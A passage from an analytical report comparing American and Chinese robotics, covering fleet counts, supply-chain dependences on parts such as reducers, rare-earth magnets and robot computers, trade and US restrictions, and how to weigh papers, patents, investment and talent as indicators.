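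|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robots | Amazon: over 1 million, worldwide | Geek+: about 56,000 delivered by end of 2024 | One company's fleet; another's total deliveries | United States has the largest known fleet; national order unclear | Poor: no count by country |
| Service and medical robot makers | 199 | 107 | Companies known to the IFR, 2024 edition | United States | Fair for companies, poor as a guide to output |
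| Consumer robots | No comparable figure | 18.6 million service robots made in 2025 | Official output | China, very probably | Fair: the official category is broad |
| Surgical robots | Intuitive: just over 11,000, worldwide | Main rivals: hundreds at most | Installed base; total sales, end of 2025 | United States, clearly | Good for Intuitive, patchy for its rivals |
| Driverless taxis: vehicles | Waymo: about 2,500 | Three companies: over 3,000 | Fleets, around the end of 2025 | China, narrowly | Fair: company figures, now a year old |
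| Driverless taxis: rides | Waymo: about 15 million | Baidu: about 10 million | Rides in 2025 | Waymo among companies; countries close | Fair: definitions differ |
| Civilian drones | Roughly 800,000 registered | About 2.2 million registered; DJI has 70 per cent or more of world sales | Registrations; estimated market share | China, clearly | Good on the order, weak on the exact share |
| Military drones | Army buying about 50,000 a year in 2025 | Possible output of over 8 million a year | Purchases; an American official's estimate of capacity | China in capacity; fleets unknown | Very poor |

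## Trace the parts, materials and trade: who depends on whom

A count of finished robots assigns each machine to one country, even when its parts come from several. Tracing the parts shows which country could interrupt the other's production. The United States depends on China for rare-earth magnets and for cheap versions of many other humanoid parts, and on Japan and Europe for factory robots. China depends on American-designed robot computers and on Japanese gearboxes, though it depends less on the gearboxes each year.

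### What is inside a robot

Actuators, the units that move the joints, make up 40 to 60 per cent of the cost of a humanoid's parts, according to *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, an April 2026 article by the consultancy McKinsey. Sensors account for 10 to 20 per cent, computing for 10 to 15 per cent, and the frame and the battery for 5 to 10 per cent each. Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and another 50 in its newest hands. A factory arm needs only six or seven motors and usually no battery, so a shortage of joint parts would affect humanoids much more.

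The percentages in the table are shares of world production capacity, taken from McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge*. The last column gives McKinsey's view of how likely a shortage is as humanoid production grows.

| Part | What it does | Main makers or countries | Shortage risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic reducer | Slows a motor in a compact joint, such as a wrist | Harmonic Drive Systems (Japan), Leaderdrive (China) | High |
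| Cycloidal reducer | Slows a motor in a joint that carries heavy loads | Nabtesco, Sumitomo (Japan), HSOAR (China) | Lower than for harmonic reducers |
| Servo motor | Turns a joint to an exact position | Yaskawa (Japan), Siemens (Germany), Inovance (China) | Low |
| Planetary roller screw | Turns rotation into a strong push, as in a leg | A few European and Asian specialists | High |
| Precision bearing | Lets a shaft turn smoothly without wobbling | China 40%, Japan 25%, Germany 20% | Low for standard types |
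| Encoder | Measures the angle of a joint | China 40%, Japan 30%, Germany 15% | Medium |
| Force and touch sensors | Measure how hard the robot pushes or grips | ATI (United States), OnRobot (Denmark), start-ups | High |
| Battery | Powers a robot that moves around | CATL (China), LG and Samsung (South Korea), Panasonic (Japan) | Low |
| Permanent magnet | Gives a small motor its strength | China 90%, Japan 3%, United States 3% | High |
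| Robot computer | Runs the AI model and coordinates the joints | Nvidia, Qualcomm (United States) | High, because of integration rather than scarcity |

Other analysts list fewer bottlenecks. VerWey cites financial research that found only roller screws, touch sensors and six-axis torque sensors too hard to mass-produce. McKinsey adds harmonic reducers, which are already made in volume but by few suppliers, and magnets, which come mostly from one country.

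Capacity shares don't measure quality. A plant that makes bearings for washing machines may count towards China's 40 per cent even if it can't make a bearing for a robot's wrist. According to McKinsey, the world has plenty of capacity to make linear guides, the rails that keep a part moving in a straight line, but few suppliers make the small, durable versions that humanoids need.

The Body Problem, a newsletter, examined the annual reports of American robotics companies and found that every company disclosed relying on single suppliers for some parts, but none named the supplier or the part.

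### How to test a dependence

To judge whether a large foreign share makes a country vulnerable, an assessor should ask whether a substitute exists, how long a switch would take and what it would cost.

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and one with ten equal suppliers scores 1,000. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. They apply the index to companies, but it also works for countries. For magnets, country shares of 90%, 3% and 3% give a score of about 8,100 (90² + 3² + 3²).

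| Part | Index by country (minimum) | Capacity outside China |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent magnets | 8,100 | 10% |
| Encoders | 2,700 | 60% |
| Precision bearings | 2,600 | 60% |
| Motor power electronics | 1,500 | 70% |

The index doesn't account for politics. Japan and Germany, both US allies, have 45 per cent of bearing capacity, so relying on them is less risky for the United States than for China. The capacity outside China also isn't spare, because its owners already have customers.

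The cost of losing a supplier has two parts:

cost = extra price per robot × robots still built + profit per robot × robots not built

The first term rises when a part's substitute is expensive, and the second rises when the part has no substitute, even if the part itself is cheap.

### Reducers: a Japanese lead that China is eroding

In a harmonic reducer, the motor turns an oval plug inside a thin, flexible metal cup. The plug presses teeth on the outside of the cup into a rigid ring that has two more teeth than the cup. If the cup has 200 teeth, each full turn of the motor moves it by only two teeth, so the joint turns 100 times more slowly than the motor. Small errors in the teeth would make the joint imprecise, and the cup must bend millions of times without cracking. A cycloidal reducer instead rolls lobed discs around a ring of pins, which makes it heavier but better at absorbing shocks.

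VerWey reports that Harmonic Drive Systems controls 80 per cent of the market for harmonic reducers, the type of gear it makes. That figure is hard to reconcile with Chinese data. GGII, a Chinese research firm, put the company's share in China at about 35 per cent in 2021, with Leaderdrive at about 25 per cent. If half the world's harmonic reducers went to China, Harmonic Drive Systems could have had at most 68 per cent of the world market, even if it had no competitors elsewhere. Its share by value could be higher because Japanese reducers cost more. The company's sales in the year to March 2025 were about 56 billion yen, roughly seven times Leaderdrive's 2024 revenue.

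GGII estimates that Nabtesco's share of the Chinese market for cycloidal reducers fell from about half in 2021 to about a third in 2024, while HSOAR's rose from about a tenth to a quarter. Morgan Stanley expects Leaderdrive to gain share too, according to China Money Network's *Morgan Stanley Raises China Humanoid Robot Shipment Forecast Amid Accelerated Adoption* (2026).

So China has cheaper substitutes, but switching to them takes time. McKinsey points to dedicated tooling, measuring equipment and long qualification, the testing a robot maker does before it accepts a new part. Testing a reducer for its full rated life of 10,000 hours would take nearly 14 months of continuous running, although engineers can shorten the test by raising the load. A Chinese maker of cheap arms or humanoids could probably do without Japanese reducers now, but a maker of high-precision arms would risk worse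 accuracy or a shorter working life.

Chinese reducer plants need very precise grinding machines, and many of the best come from Japan, Germany and Switzerland. China may therefore still depend on foreign machines even as its share of reducers rises.

The United States could get reducers without China, since Harmonic Drive has plants in Massachusetts, Germany and Japan. The price difference is tolerable for most robots. If a humanoid uses 14 harmonic reducers, at $200 each from a Chinese supplier or $500 from a Japanese one, switching to the Japanese supplier adds $4,200. That is 21% of the price of a $20,000 robot but only about 2% of the price of a $200,000 one. Volume would be a harder problem, because reducer makers cannot expand quickly if humanoid orders surge.

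### Rare-earth magnets: cheap, and very hard to replace

The strongest motors use magnets of neodymium, iron and boron. Makers often add a little dysprosium or terbium, two scarcer rare earths, to keep the magnet strong when the motor gets hot. McKinsey estimates that China has about 69 per cent of rare-earth mining and 90 per cent of processing and magnet capacity. A new mine elsewhere therefore doesn't end dependence on China if its ore goes there for refining.

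China showed in 2025 that it could use this position. On 4 April, during a tariff dispute with the United States, its commerce ministry began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets containing them. Magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, but recovered over the summer as the ministry issued licences. Musk said the restrictions had affected Optimus production.

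On 9 October the ministry announced much wider rules that added five rare earths and extended licensing to some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese material. After President Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of that month, China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026. The suspension did not cover the April licensing system, which had no expiry date. An assessor writing now needs to check whether Beijing renewed the suspension, because without a renewal the October rules are back in force.

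Substitutes exist, but they make robots worse. Ferrite magnets contain no rare earths, but they are much weaker, so a motor needs more of them and becomes heavier. A magnet without dysprosium or terbium is not covered by the April controls, but it may lose strength in a hot, tightly packed joint.

Humanoid robots do not yet require large quantities of these magnets. Analysts commonly assume that each robot contains two to four kilograms. According to China Money Network, Morgan Stanley forecast 50,000 humanoids for the Chinese market in 2026, which would need 200 tonnes at four kilograms each. MP Materials, an American mining company, designed its Texas magnet plant to make about 1,000 tonnes a year, five times that amount, although the plant has other customers, including General Motors. But Counterpoint Research's *Tesla to Leverage EV Experience and Chinese Partners to Ace Humanoids Market*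 reports that Tesla plans to make 20,000 Optimus robots a week, which at four kilograms each would take more than 4,000 tonnes of magnets a year.

Price is hardly an obstacle. Even at $200 a kilogram, four kilograms would cost $800, less than 2 per cent of one $46,000 estimate for the parts of an Optimus. The damage would come from the robots that manufacturers could not finish, which is the second term of the formula.

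Estimates of how long a switch would take vary with what the new supplier has to build. A Wccftech article about Morgan Stanley's research reports lead times of up to 20 years for new rare-earth facilities. A magnet factory alone can take much less time. When the US government bought a stake in MP Materials in July 2025, the company planned to open a second magnet plant in 2028. Japan offers the best evidence of how long a whole country might need. After China restricted its supplies in 2010, Japan took more than a decade to cut the Chinese share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent.

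A stockpile could cover part of the gap. Two hundred tonnes at $200 a kilogram would cost $40 million, a modest sum for a government. But makers shape each magnet for a particular motor, so stockpiled magnets would be useless for the next design. Stockpiled refined metal would still need a factory to turn it into magnets.

### Robot computers: where China depends on the United States

Most humanoid makers buy a ready-made onboard computer, usually from Nvidia's Jetson series, according to McKinsey. Among Chinese makers, Unitree sells versions of its G1 with a Jetson computer, and Galbot has adopted Jetson Thor, which Nvidia launched in 2025. *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's hearing* (Cheung, 2025) listed high-performance AI chips and torque sensors among the robot parts for which China still relied on foreign suppliers.

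Chinese alternatives include robot computers from D-Robotics, a spin-off from the car-chip designer Horizon Robotics, and chips from Rockchip and Huawei that can do some of the same work. Walking or dancing needs little computing power, so a cheap chip is often enough. The Chinese products fall behind when a robot has to run a large vision-language-action model without a connection to a data centre. Such a model turns camera images and an instruction into movements.

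Advertised speeds exaggerate such gaps unless they refer to the same kind of arithmetic. Nvidia rates Thor at 2,070 trillion operations a second, but only for 4-bit numbers and with a method that skips some of the calculations. The rating for 8-bit numbers is half that with skipping and a quarter without it. Comparing the 2,070 figure with a Chinese chip's 8-bit rating without skipping would overstate Nvidia's lead fourfold.

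Most of the cost of switching chips is in software, because developers have built their programs around Nvidia's tools and would have to adapt and retest them. McKinsey describes computing as a bottleneck of integration and safety certification, because there is no standard robot computer that suppliers could simply replace. The hardware itself is a small expense. Nvidia priced the Thor module at about $3,000 each for orders of a thousand or more.

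Washington has only partly used this dependence. The export controls it introduced from 2022 mainly restricted data-centre chips, and Chinese companies continued to buy Jetson computers. The controls still affect robotics because companies train their models in data centres. If Washington also stopped Jetson sales, Chinese robots would probably perform worse and take longer to develop, but shipments would fall less because most current buyers want machines for research, education or shows. A ban would also give Chinese chip designers the customers they need to improve their chips.

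Whether a chip is "domestic" also needs checking. Horizon Robotics designs its chips in China but has relied on TSMC of Taiwan to make them. TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, says China aims to start by replacing the foreign parts that move and power humanoid robots, which fits the evidence that replacing foreign computing parts will take longer.

### What a humanoid would cost without Chinese parts

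The most quoted estimate of American dependence is that a humanoid's parts cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. RoboHorizon's *The Real Humanoid Robot War Is Fought in the Supply Chain* (2026) takes these figures from McKinsey, which was citing another analysis. The investment newsletter *Humanoid Buy #2* (Trader Joe, 2026) attributes nearly identical figures to Morgan Stanley and dates them to 2025. Morgan Stanley's public summary of its April 2025 report, *Humanoids* (2025), contains neither number, and the full report is available only to clients. An article about the same research, *Humanoid robots seen as $5 trillion global opportunity at Morgan Stanley*, reports that Chinese components cost roughly a third as much as those from elsewhere. Since $46,000 is 35 per cent of $131,000, this is probably the same estimate and should not count as confirmation.

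The figures cover only the parts of one robot, Tesla's Optimus Gen 2, which was already an old model by 2026. They exclude assembly, software and development. They also compare two complete supply chains, whereas a company would start by replacing whichever Chinese parts were riskiest or easiest to replace. "Without China" includes Japanese, Korean and European suppliers, so $131,000 is not the cost of parts for an all-American robot. The published versions don't explain how the bank treated a Japanese motor with Chinese magnets.

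If $6,000 of the $46,000 went on computers that were not Chinese to begin with, the estimate also implies that the cost of the remaining parts would more than triple, from $40,000 to $125,000.

The $46,000 figure does not represent humanoids in general. Unitree's robots, many of them much smaller than Optimus, cost only about $10,000 each to make, judging by the average price and margin in CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026). Counterpoint estimates that the newer Optimus V3 costs more than $60,000 to make in late 2026, even with Chinese partners, and that its hands account for nearly 20 per cent of the parts cost.

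Liao (2026), in *China's price war cuts humanoid robot hand costs in half*, reports that competition has halved the cost of robot hands in China, while high-precision parts have been harder to make cheaper. If hands account for a fifth of a robot's parts cost, halving their price cuts the total parts cost by a tenth.

The exact ratio is therefore doubtful, though its direction is clear. Morgan Stanley found few American alternatives for screws, reducers, motors and batteries, according to its public summary. McKinsey attributes China's advantage to its electric-car industry, which already makes motors, magnets, bearings and power electronics in huge volumes. An extra cost of $85,000 a robot would make Tesla's plan for a cheap mass-market machine unworkable. It would matter much less to Agility, whose latest orders average about $300,000 a robot.

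### Trade in finished robots

American factories buy most of their robots from Japanese and European companies. In *Testimony of Evan Beard*, Beard (2026) told Congress that his New York start-up, Standard Bots, is America's largest industrial robot manufacturer. The claim holds only for American-owned firms, since foreign companies such as ABB, which has a plant in Michigan, also build robots in the United States. The fact that a start-up can make this claim shows how little American-owned industry remains in this market.

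SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, agreed to buy ABB's robotics division for $5.4 billion, which would put three of the Big Four robot makers under Japanese owners and leave KUKA under a Chinese one. The United States depends on these companies, but this dependence scores low on the test because several of them compete, their governments are American allies, and some of the robots are made in American plants.

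China, by contrast, exported $1.742 billion of industrial robots in 2025, nearly $400 million more than it imported, if December imports matched the monthly average for the first eleven months. Chinese customs officials described 2025 as the first year with such a surplus.

China's surplus would look far bigger if measured in units instead of value. If exported robots averaged $10,000 and imported ones $30,000, China would have exported about 174,000 robots and imported 45,000, almost four to one, although exports were worth only 28 per cent more than imports. Units are better for judging how many foreign factories use robots from China, while value is better for judging whether China has replaced the expensive machines it used to import.

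Neither measure shows how much of an exported robot is Chinese. Customs officers record its full value even if the reducers came from Japan and the robot from a foreign-owned plant in Shanghai. Changes in tariff codes can also distort the figures. In 2022, the international system added a separate code for industrial robots that lift and handle goods (8428.70), alongside the older code for robots not covered elsewhere (8479.50). A long series based on the older code alone may show a fall in trade only because some robots were reclassified.

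### China's localisation targets

An assessor can check this progress against China's published targets. A technical roadmap accompanying Made in China 2025, the 2015 industrial strategy, called for Chinese brands to supply 50 per cent of the country's industrial robots by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025. They reached 30 per cent and 55 per cent. In 2025, Chinese suppliers installed about 53,000 fewer robots than they needed to meet the second target.

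The Chinese government's robot plan for 2016 to 2020 aimed for Chinese reducers, servo motors and controllers to win more than 50 per cent of the market. China almost certainly missed that goal in cycloidal reducers, because Nabtesco alone still held about half of the market in 2021. By 2024 Nabtesco's share had fallen to a third, and Chinese makers had probably passed 50 per cent. The targets were a good guide to which foreign parts China would try to replace, but they predicted the timing poorly.

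Later plans rely less on such percentages. The industry ministry's 2023 guidelines for humanoids called for a "secure and reliable" supply chain by 2027 but did not define "secure" or "reliable". IFR describes the Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 as a shift from ordinary automation to robots with AI, and expects humanoids to enter the market on a significant scale only towards the end of that period.

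Companies still advertise local content. In a July 2026 headline, the Global Times reported a four-legged "centaur" robot with 95 per cent of its core components made in China. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a share of the number of components or of their value. If the other 5 per cent includes the main computer, the robot may depend on a foreign supplier as much as a robot with half its parts from abroad.

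### The American response

The Federal Communications Commission must authorise most devices that send or receive radio signals before companies can sell them in the United States. On 28 July 2026 it added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that it considers a security risk. In its notice, the FCC (2026) cites dependence on foreign supply and the risk that someone could spy through a robot or control it remotely.

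The US ban on robot imports covers only new models, which CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products* (2026) explains below a title that sounds broader. Unitree can keep selling its G1, H2 and R1 humanoids and its current robot dogs because the FCC had already authorised them, according to Ma's *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (2026). Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* reports that makers may also keep updating the software of authorised robots until at least 1 January 2029.

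The rule covers mobile robots. The definition summarised in Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* includes autonomous warehouse vehicles as well as humanoids and quadrupeds, so the rule also matters to Chinese suppliers such as Geek+. It does not cover ordinary arms bolted to a factory floor, so American car plants can keep buying them from Japan.

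Legally, the rule applies to robots from every foreign country, but the Department of War can exempt a model or a whole class. Ma cites a Reuters report that many non-Chinese suppliers are likely to receive exemptions. If they do, the rule will in effect be a ban on new Chinese models. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* reports that lawyers commonly read it that way.

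US import restrictions do limited immediate harm to Unitree, China's leading maker. The United States provided 13.3 per cent of its revenue in the latest period in its prospectus, down from 19.5 per cent in the previous period. American laboratories that rely on cheap Unitree robots may feel the loss of future models sooner than the company does. TrendForce's *US Restrictions on Humanoid Robot Imports Temporarily Curb Chinese Competition* (2026) expects Tesla, Figure and Agility to gain an advantage at home, and suppliers in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea to benefit as American makers look for other sources. Robotics Center (2026) names another likely winner, Ghost Robotics, a majority South Korean-owned American company that sells robot dogs to the US government.

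The measure does much less about parts. The FCC's entry for drones includes critical components, but its entry for robots names only the devices. The government's definition of "foreign-produced" will determine how much foreign content a robot assembled in Texas may have. At an April hearing covered in Nextgov's *US needs to flesh out strategy to counter China's robotics advances* (2026), members of Congress had already complained that American robots often contain Chinese parts and that Washington lacked a full strategy to address this. A bill announced in June also targets the robots themselves, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Obernolte, McClellan Introduce Legislation to Ban Dangerous Chinese Robots* (2026).

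Tariffs can apply to robot parts. In September 2025, the Commerce Department opened an investigation of imported robots and industrial machinery under Section 232, a law that lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. CSET submitted evidence on the robot supply chain. The White House followed with a proclamation on 28 October 2026 that concerns parts and components as well as finished robots.

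A duty on finished robots protects American makers from foreign competitors, while a duty on reducers, motors or magnets raises those makers' costs. For a humanoid with $46,000 of imported parts, a hypothetical 25 per cent duty would add $11,500, far less than the extra $85,000 that Morgan Stanley's estimate implies for leaving Chinese suppliers altogether. A duty of that size would bring in revenue and might shift some purchases of parts that are easier to source elsewhere, but most makers would find it cheaper to pay the duty than to give up Chinese suppliers. It would also raise the price of the factory robots that American manufacturers buy from Japan and Europe, unless the government exempted them.

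After the FCC's decision, China's commerce ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States persisted. Delaying export licences for magnets would be the most obvious one, since a delay of a few months could stop an American assembly line while costing Chinese exporters very little in lost sales.

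## Weigh the research: papers, patents, investment and people

Analysts who want to know which country will lead in ten years look at research papers, patents, investment and the supply of trained people. China leads in papers and patents by most counts. American papers and patents score higher on average, and American companies have attracted more private money. These indicators change before sales do, but they don't necessarily predict sales, and some have a poor record of doing so.

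### Papers

Researchers published about 258,000 robotics articles between 2018 and 2023, according to the CSET data in VerWey's primer. China accounted for 28 per cent, the United States for 16 per cent and Japan for 7 per cent. American articles averaged about 19 citations, Chinese ones 10 and Japanese ones 6. Multiplying articles by average citations gives roughly 780,000 citations for the United States and 720,000 for China, so the two were almost level by this measure even though China published 75 per cent more articles.

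CSET uses machine learning to identify robotics papers. *China’s Robotics Patent Landscape* (Abdulla, 2021) used an earlier version of the data that covered only papers in English, which would miss anything Chinese engineers published only in Chinese.

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, counts only the most cited 10% of papers in its technology tracker. In the 2026 update, covering 2021 to 2025, ASPI raised advanced robotics from a medium to a high risk of Chinese "monopoly". A high rating means that China publishes more than three times as many of these papers as any other country and has at least eight of the ten leading institutions. "Monopoly" here refers to research, not sales, and ASPI says the tracker doesn't measure how advanced a country currently is in a technology.

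The two results are hard to reconcile. If China publishes 1.75 times as many papers as the United States but more than three times as many of the most cited ones, a Chinese paper must be at least 1.7 times as likely to reach the top tenth. Yet CSET found that Chinese papers receive about half as many citations on average. The two studies cover different periods and may define robotics differently. Averages also depend heavily on a few highly cited papers. One paper with 5,000 citations adds 50 to the average of a hundred papers, but only one to ASPI's count of top papers.

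The choice of fields also matters, because a list with many emerging technologies will favour China. *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies*, e-mc2.gr's repost of a Nature news story about the previous update, reports that China is more likely to lead in new technologies than in established ones such as semiconductor chips.

Citation counts are also skewed because researchers tend to cite colleagues from their own country. The economists Shumin Qiu, Claudia Steinwender and Pierre Azoulay found in *Paper Tiger?* (2025) that this home bias is larger in China than in any other major country. After they corrected for it, China ranked fourth in the world for citations, behind the United States, Britain and Germany. They studied science in general, so the correction for robotics could be larger or smaller.

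Citations also take years to build up. A paper from late 2025 has had little time to collect any, so the newest research, which matters most for a forecast, is the hardest to judge.

A much-quoted Nature Index count lists 285 robotics articles from China and 119 from the United States. The index covers only selected journals, mostly in the natural and health sciences, so it captures a tiny part of the field. CSET counted about 12,000 robotics articles a year from China alone.

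Roboticists publish much of their best work at conferences, especially the two largest, ICRA and IROS. An assessor can count authors' affiliations in the programmes, but the counts may favour the host country because researchers find it easier to attend a conference at home. IROS was in Hangzhou in 2025 and Pittsburgh in 2026, so a fall in the Chinese share between those years might reflect only the change of venue. Combining IROS 2025 with ICRA 2025, which was in Atlanta, should roughly balance the two home advantages.

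An assessor may learn more from who publishes the papers than from how many there are. Seven of the ten most productive academic organisations in CSET's data were Chinese, but no Chinese company was among the ten most productive firms, which included Google, Nvidia, Bosch, Honda and Samsung. Chinese research could be staying in universities, or Chinese companies could see little benefit in publishing, since Chinese makers dominate humanoid sales without appearing on the list.

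### Patents: what a count includes

In the most quoted patent figures, China has 7,705 humanoid patents over five years and the United States has 1,561. These figures come from Morgan Stanley's *Robot Almanac*. The South China Morning Post and then many other sites, including that of Cuba's communications ministry (MINCOM), repeated them, so all of these count as one source.

Morgan Stanley probably sorted the patents by the office that received them, because an earlier count by the bank lists the World Intellectual Property Organization, which handles international applications, alongside countries. Chinascope's *People's Daily*, a translated summary of a March 2025 newspaper article, gives that count as 5,688 for China, 1,483 for the United States, 1,195 for Japan and 1,123 for the organisation. If the bank did sort by office, a patent that Honda files in Beijing counts as Chinese, and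 the figures reflect where companies want protection as much as where they invent.

A patent count also depends on three definitions.

A patent office may refuse an application, so only a grant shows that the invention has passed examination. China also grants utility models, which cost less than patents and have a lower threshold for novelty. Abdulla excluded these and still found that China had led the world in granted robotics patents since 2015.

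A patent family groups all the documents that protect one invention. If a company patents a robot hand in China, the United States, Japan and Germany, it has four patents but one family. Counting families instead of patents therefore removes the advantage that companies gain by filing abroad.

The search terms used to count patents can change which country appears to lead. PatSnap published two reports in 2026 with almost identical titles. *Humanoid Robot Patent Landscape 2026* found 5,446 patent families and named the United States as the leading jurisdiction, while *Humanoid Robots Patent Landscape 2026* found 8,105 and named China.

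More careful counts put China ahead in humanoid patents. *China tightens humanoid patent grip with 60% share* (Byun, 2026) reports data from South Korea's patent office covering the world's five largest patent offices. LexisNexis, which sells patent data, analysed more than 26,000 patent families and assigned them to countries by where the inventors worked. CNMRA published a count by a Chinese industry alliance.

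| Counter | What it counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byun | Humanoid patents at the five largest offices, first half of 2026 | 60.8% | 21.8% |
| Byun | Patents on AI models for robots, same offices | 66.3% | 14.1% |
| LexisNexis | Active families on human-like bodies and walking, end of 2025 | 73% | 5% |
| LexisNexis | The same families, weighted by strength | 63% | 11% |
| CNMRA | Humanoid patents worldwide to January 2026 | about 48% | no comparable figure |

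Counts of the newest filings are the least reliable. The Korean data list 2,573 Chinese and 640 American applications for 2025, a ratio of four to one. For the first half of 2026 they list 1,584 and 113, or fourteen to one. Patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after filing, so most of those from 2026 are still unpublished. Chinese applicants often ask for early publication because it lets examination start sooner, which probably explains much of the jump in the ratio.

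### Patents: quality and owners

Filing a patent abroad costs money, so it suggests that the owner expects the invention to be worth something. Abdulla found that owners had published about 5 per cent of Chinese robotics patents outside their home country, compared with about half of American and Japanese ones. CSET counted more than 25,000 robotics patents granted to China between 2005 and 2019 and 9,500 to the United States. At Abdulla's percentages, about 1,250 of the Chinese patents and 4,750 of the American ones would have been published abroad, which puts the United States ahead. But China is the world's largest robot market, and a company that sells only there has little reason to file elsewhere.

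LexisNexis measures a patent's strength by how much later inventions build on it and how many markets it covers. Dividing each country's share of strength by its share of patent families shows that the average American family on humanoid bodies is about two and a half times as strong as the average Chinese one. China's combined portfolio is still almost six times as strong as the American one. Wide market coverage raises the score, so the score partly measures plans to export.

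MLex (2026) reports the same results, but it belongs to the same group as LexisNexis and adds no independent evidence. OODA Loop's *China leads world in robotics and other physical AI patents* summarises a Nikkei analysis that was also done with LexisNexis's help. That analysis covers AI in cars as well as robots, and its leading patent holders include Baidu and Huawei.

People often object that Chinese patents come from universities that never make anything, but Abdulla's paper doesn't show that universities file nearly all of them. Its chart of owners covers only the 25 largest filers in each country, drawn from patents granted since 2005. Thousands of small companies could have held most Chinese patents without any of them appearing in it. The paper therefore doesn't support the finding, repeated by VerWey, that university affiliates accounted for 92 per cent of all Chinese robotics patent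 filings between 2015 and 2019.

Companies now hold 58 per cent of Chinese patent families in LexisNexis's three humanoid technologies, and research institutions hold 39 per cent. In the United States, companies hold 86 per cent. According to the CNMRA article, companies are also the main filers in China, with UBTECH first in 2025 at 79 patents and AgiBot second at 75. Universities' role has probably shrunk, but comparing the earlier 92 per cent with 39 per cent doesn't show by how much, because the 92 per cent covers only the largest filers in all of robotics, while the 39 per cent covers every owner in the three humanoid technologies.

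The incentives to file patents have changed as well. Local governments used to pay inventors to file. Shanghai reportedly offered up to 2,000 yuan for a granted patent plus 80 per cent of the filing cost. In January 2021, Beijing announced an end to most of these subsidies and told universities to stop using the number of applications to evaluate staff. Filings on humanoid bodies began to rise sharply in 2023, so the old subsidies cannot explain the recent boom. Other rewards remain, and Abdulla notes that patents can help a company qualify for lower taxes and for a listing on Shanghai's technology board, where Unitree now trades.

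### Investment

American robotics companies have received about half of the roughly $100 billion invested worldwide since 2018, and Chinese companies 24 per cent, according to the estimate that VerWey considers too high. CSET's own data show a smaller gap in the number of companies that received investment over a decade, with 327 in the United States and 263 in China.

China appears to be much closer in humanoids. According to CnTechPost, Morgan Stanley found that venture investment in humanoids in the first months of 2026 had already passed the total for all of 2025, and that the Chinese market contributed about 46 per cent. It is unclear whether Chinese companies received that share or Chinese investors provided it. The remaining 54 per cent covers all other countries, not just the United States. The earlier figure of 24 per cent covers robotics in general, so comparing it with the 46 per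 cent for humanoids does not show that China has caught up.

American funding rounds can be much larger than Chinese ones. Figure raised more than $1 billion in September 2025, and Skild AI, which makes AI models for robots, raised about $1.4 billion in January 2026. Galbot raised about $150 million in June 2025, in one of the largest rounds in China that year. However, engineers and parts cost less in China, so a dollar buys more development there.

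Investment totals vary mainly because analysts disagree about what counts as robotics. PitchBook counted $4.6 billion of investment in humanoid companies over five years and $20.5 billion in warehouse robotics. Waymo alone raised $16 billion in February 2026, much of it from Alphabet. An analyst who includes driverless cars will therefore find a far larger American lead than one who doesn't.

Classification by country is uncertain too. Using CSET's data, VerWey gives Rokid, a smart-glasses maker founded in Hangzhou, as an example of an American robotics company. The Chinese examples include Megvii, best known for face recognition.

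Venture totals also leave out money that companies raise on stock exchanges, such as the proceeds of Unitree's listing, and money they spend from their own profits, such as Tesla's spending on Optimus.

Chinese state funds need separate treatment because their announced size is a target. The state provides part of the money and hopes that local governments, banks and companies will supply the rest. In March 2025, China's economic planning agency announced a national venture fund that it expected to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan (about $138 billion) over 20 years. That averages about $7 billion a year, which robotics must share with fields such as AI and quantum technology.

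Earlier Chinese government funds often raised less than their targets. CSET researchers found that by early 2020 these funds had raised less than 5 trillion yuan of a targeted 11 trillion. If the new fund raised the same share of its target, it would have about $3 billion a year for all its fields. An assessor should count only what a fund has paid to robotics companies. These payments are often part of ordinary venture rounds, so adding state funding to a venture total can count the same money twice.

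American public support is also easy to miss, since much of it reaches robotics as research grants and military contracts, which venture databases ignore.

### People

China trains more engineers than the United States. CSET projected in 2021 that Chinese universities would award more than 77,000 doctorates a year in science, technology, engineering and mathematics by 2025, compared with about 40,000 in the United States. Hundreds of Chinese universities have also added an undergraduate degree in robot engineering since 2016. But the doctorate figures include fields such as chemistry, and the number of new degree courses doesn't show how well they train graduates.

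The best-known data on where researchers train and work cover AI, not robotics. MacroPolo, the former in-house think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, traced researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In 2022, 47 per cent of the top tier of these researchers had taken their first degree in China and 18 per cent in the United States. But 42 per cent worked in the United States and 28 per cent in China, compared with 59 and 11 per cent in 2019.

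The American lead therefore depends heavily on people who grew up elsewhere, and visa rules can weaken it faster than universities can train replacements. In September 2025, the United States introduced a $100,000 fee for many new H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire foreign specialists. Researchers also return home. Wang He, the founder of Galbot, studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing and earned a doctorate at Stanford before going back to China. Wang would be counted under the United States in a tally of doctorates but under China in a tally of company founders.

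Conference data leave out most of the people who make robots affordable. An engineer who redesigns a gearbox so that a factory can build it in half the time seldom publishes a paper about the work. The number of experienced production engineers in each country would better indicate manufacturing strength, but official job categories rarely separate robotics from other machinery.

### Which indicators predict industrial strength

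Of these measures, papers have been the least reliable guide to industrial leadership. Japanese articles received fewer citations on average than American or Chinese ones, but in a 2021 paper, Abdulla described Japan as the world's top robot manufacturer. The United States had the most-cited research but bought most of its factory robots from Japan and Europe.

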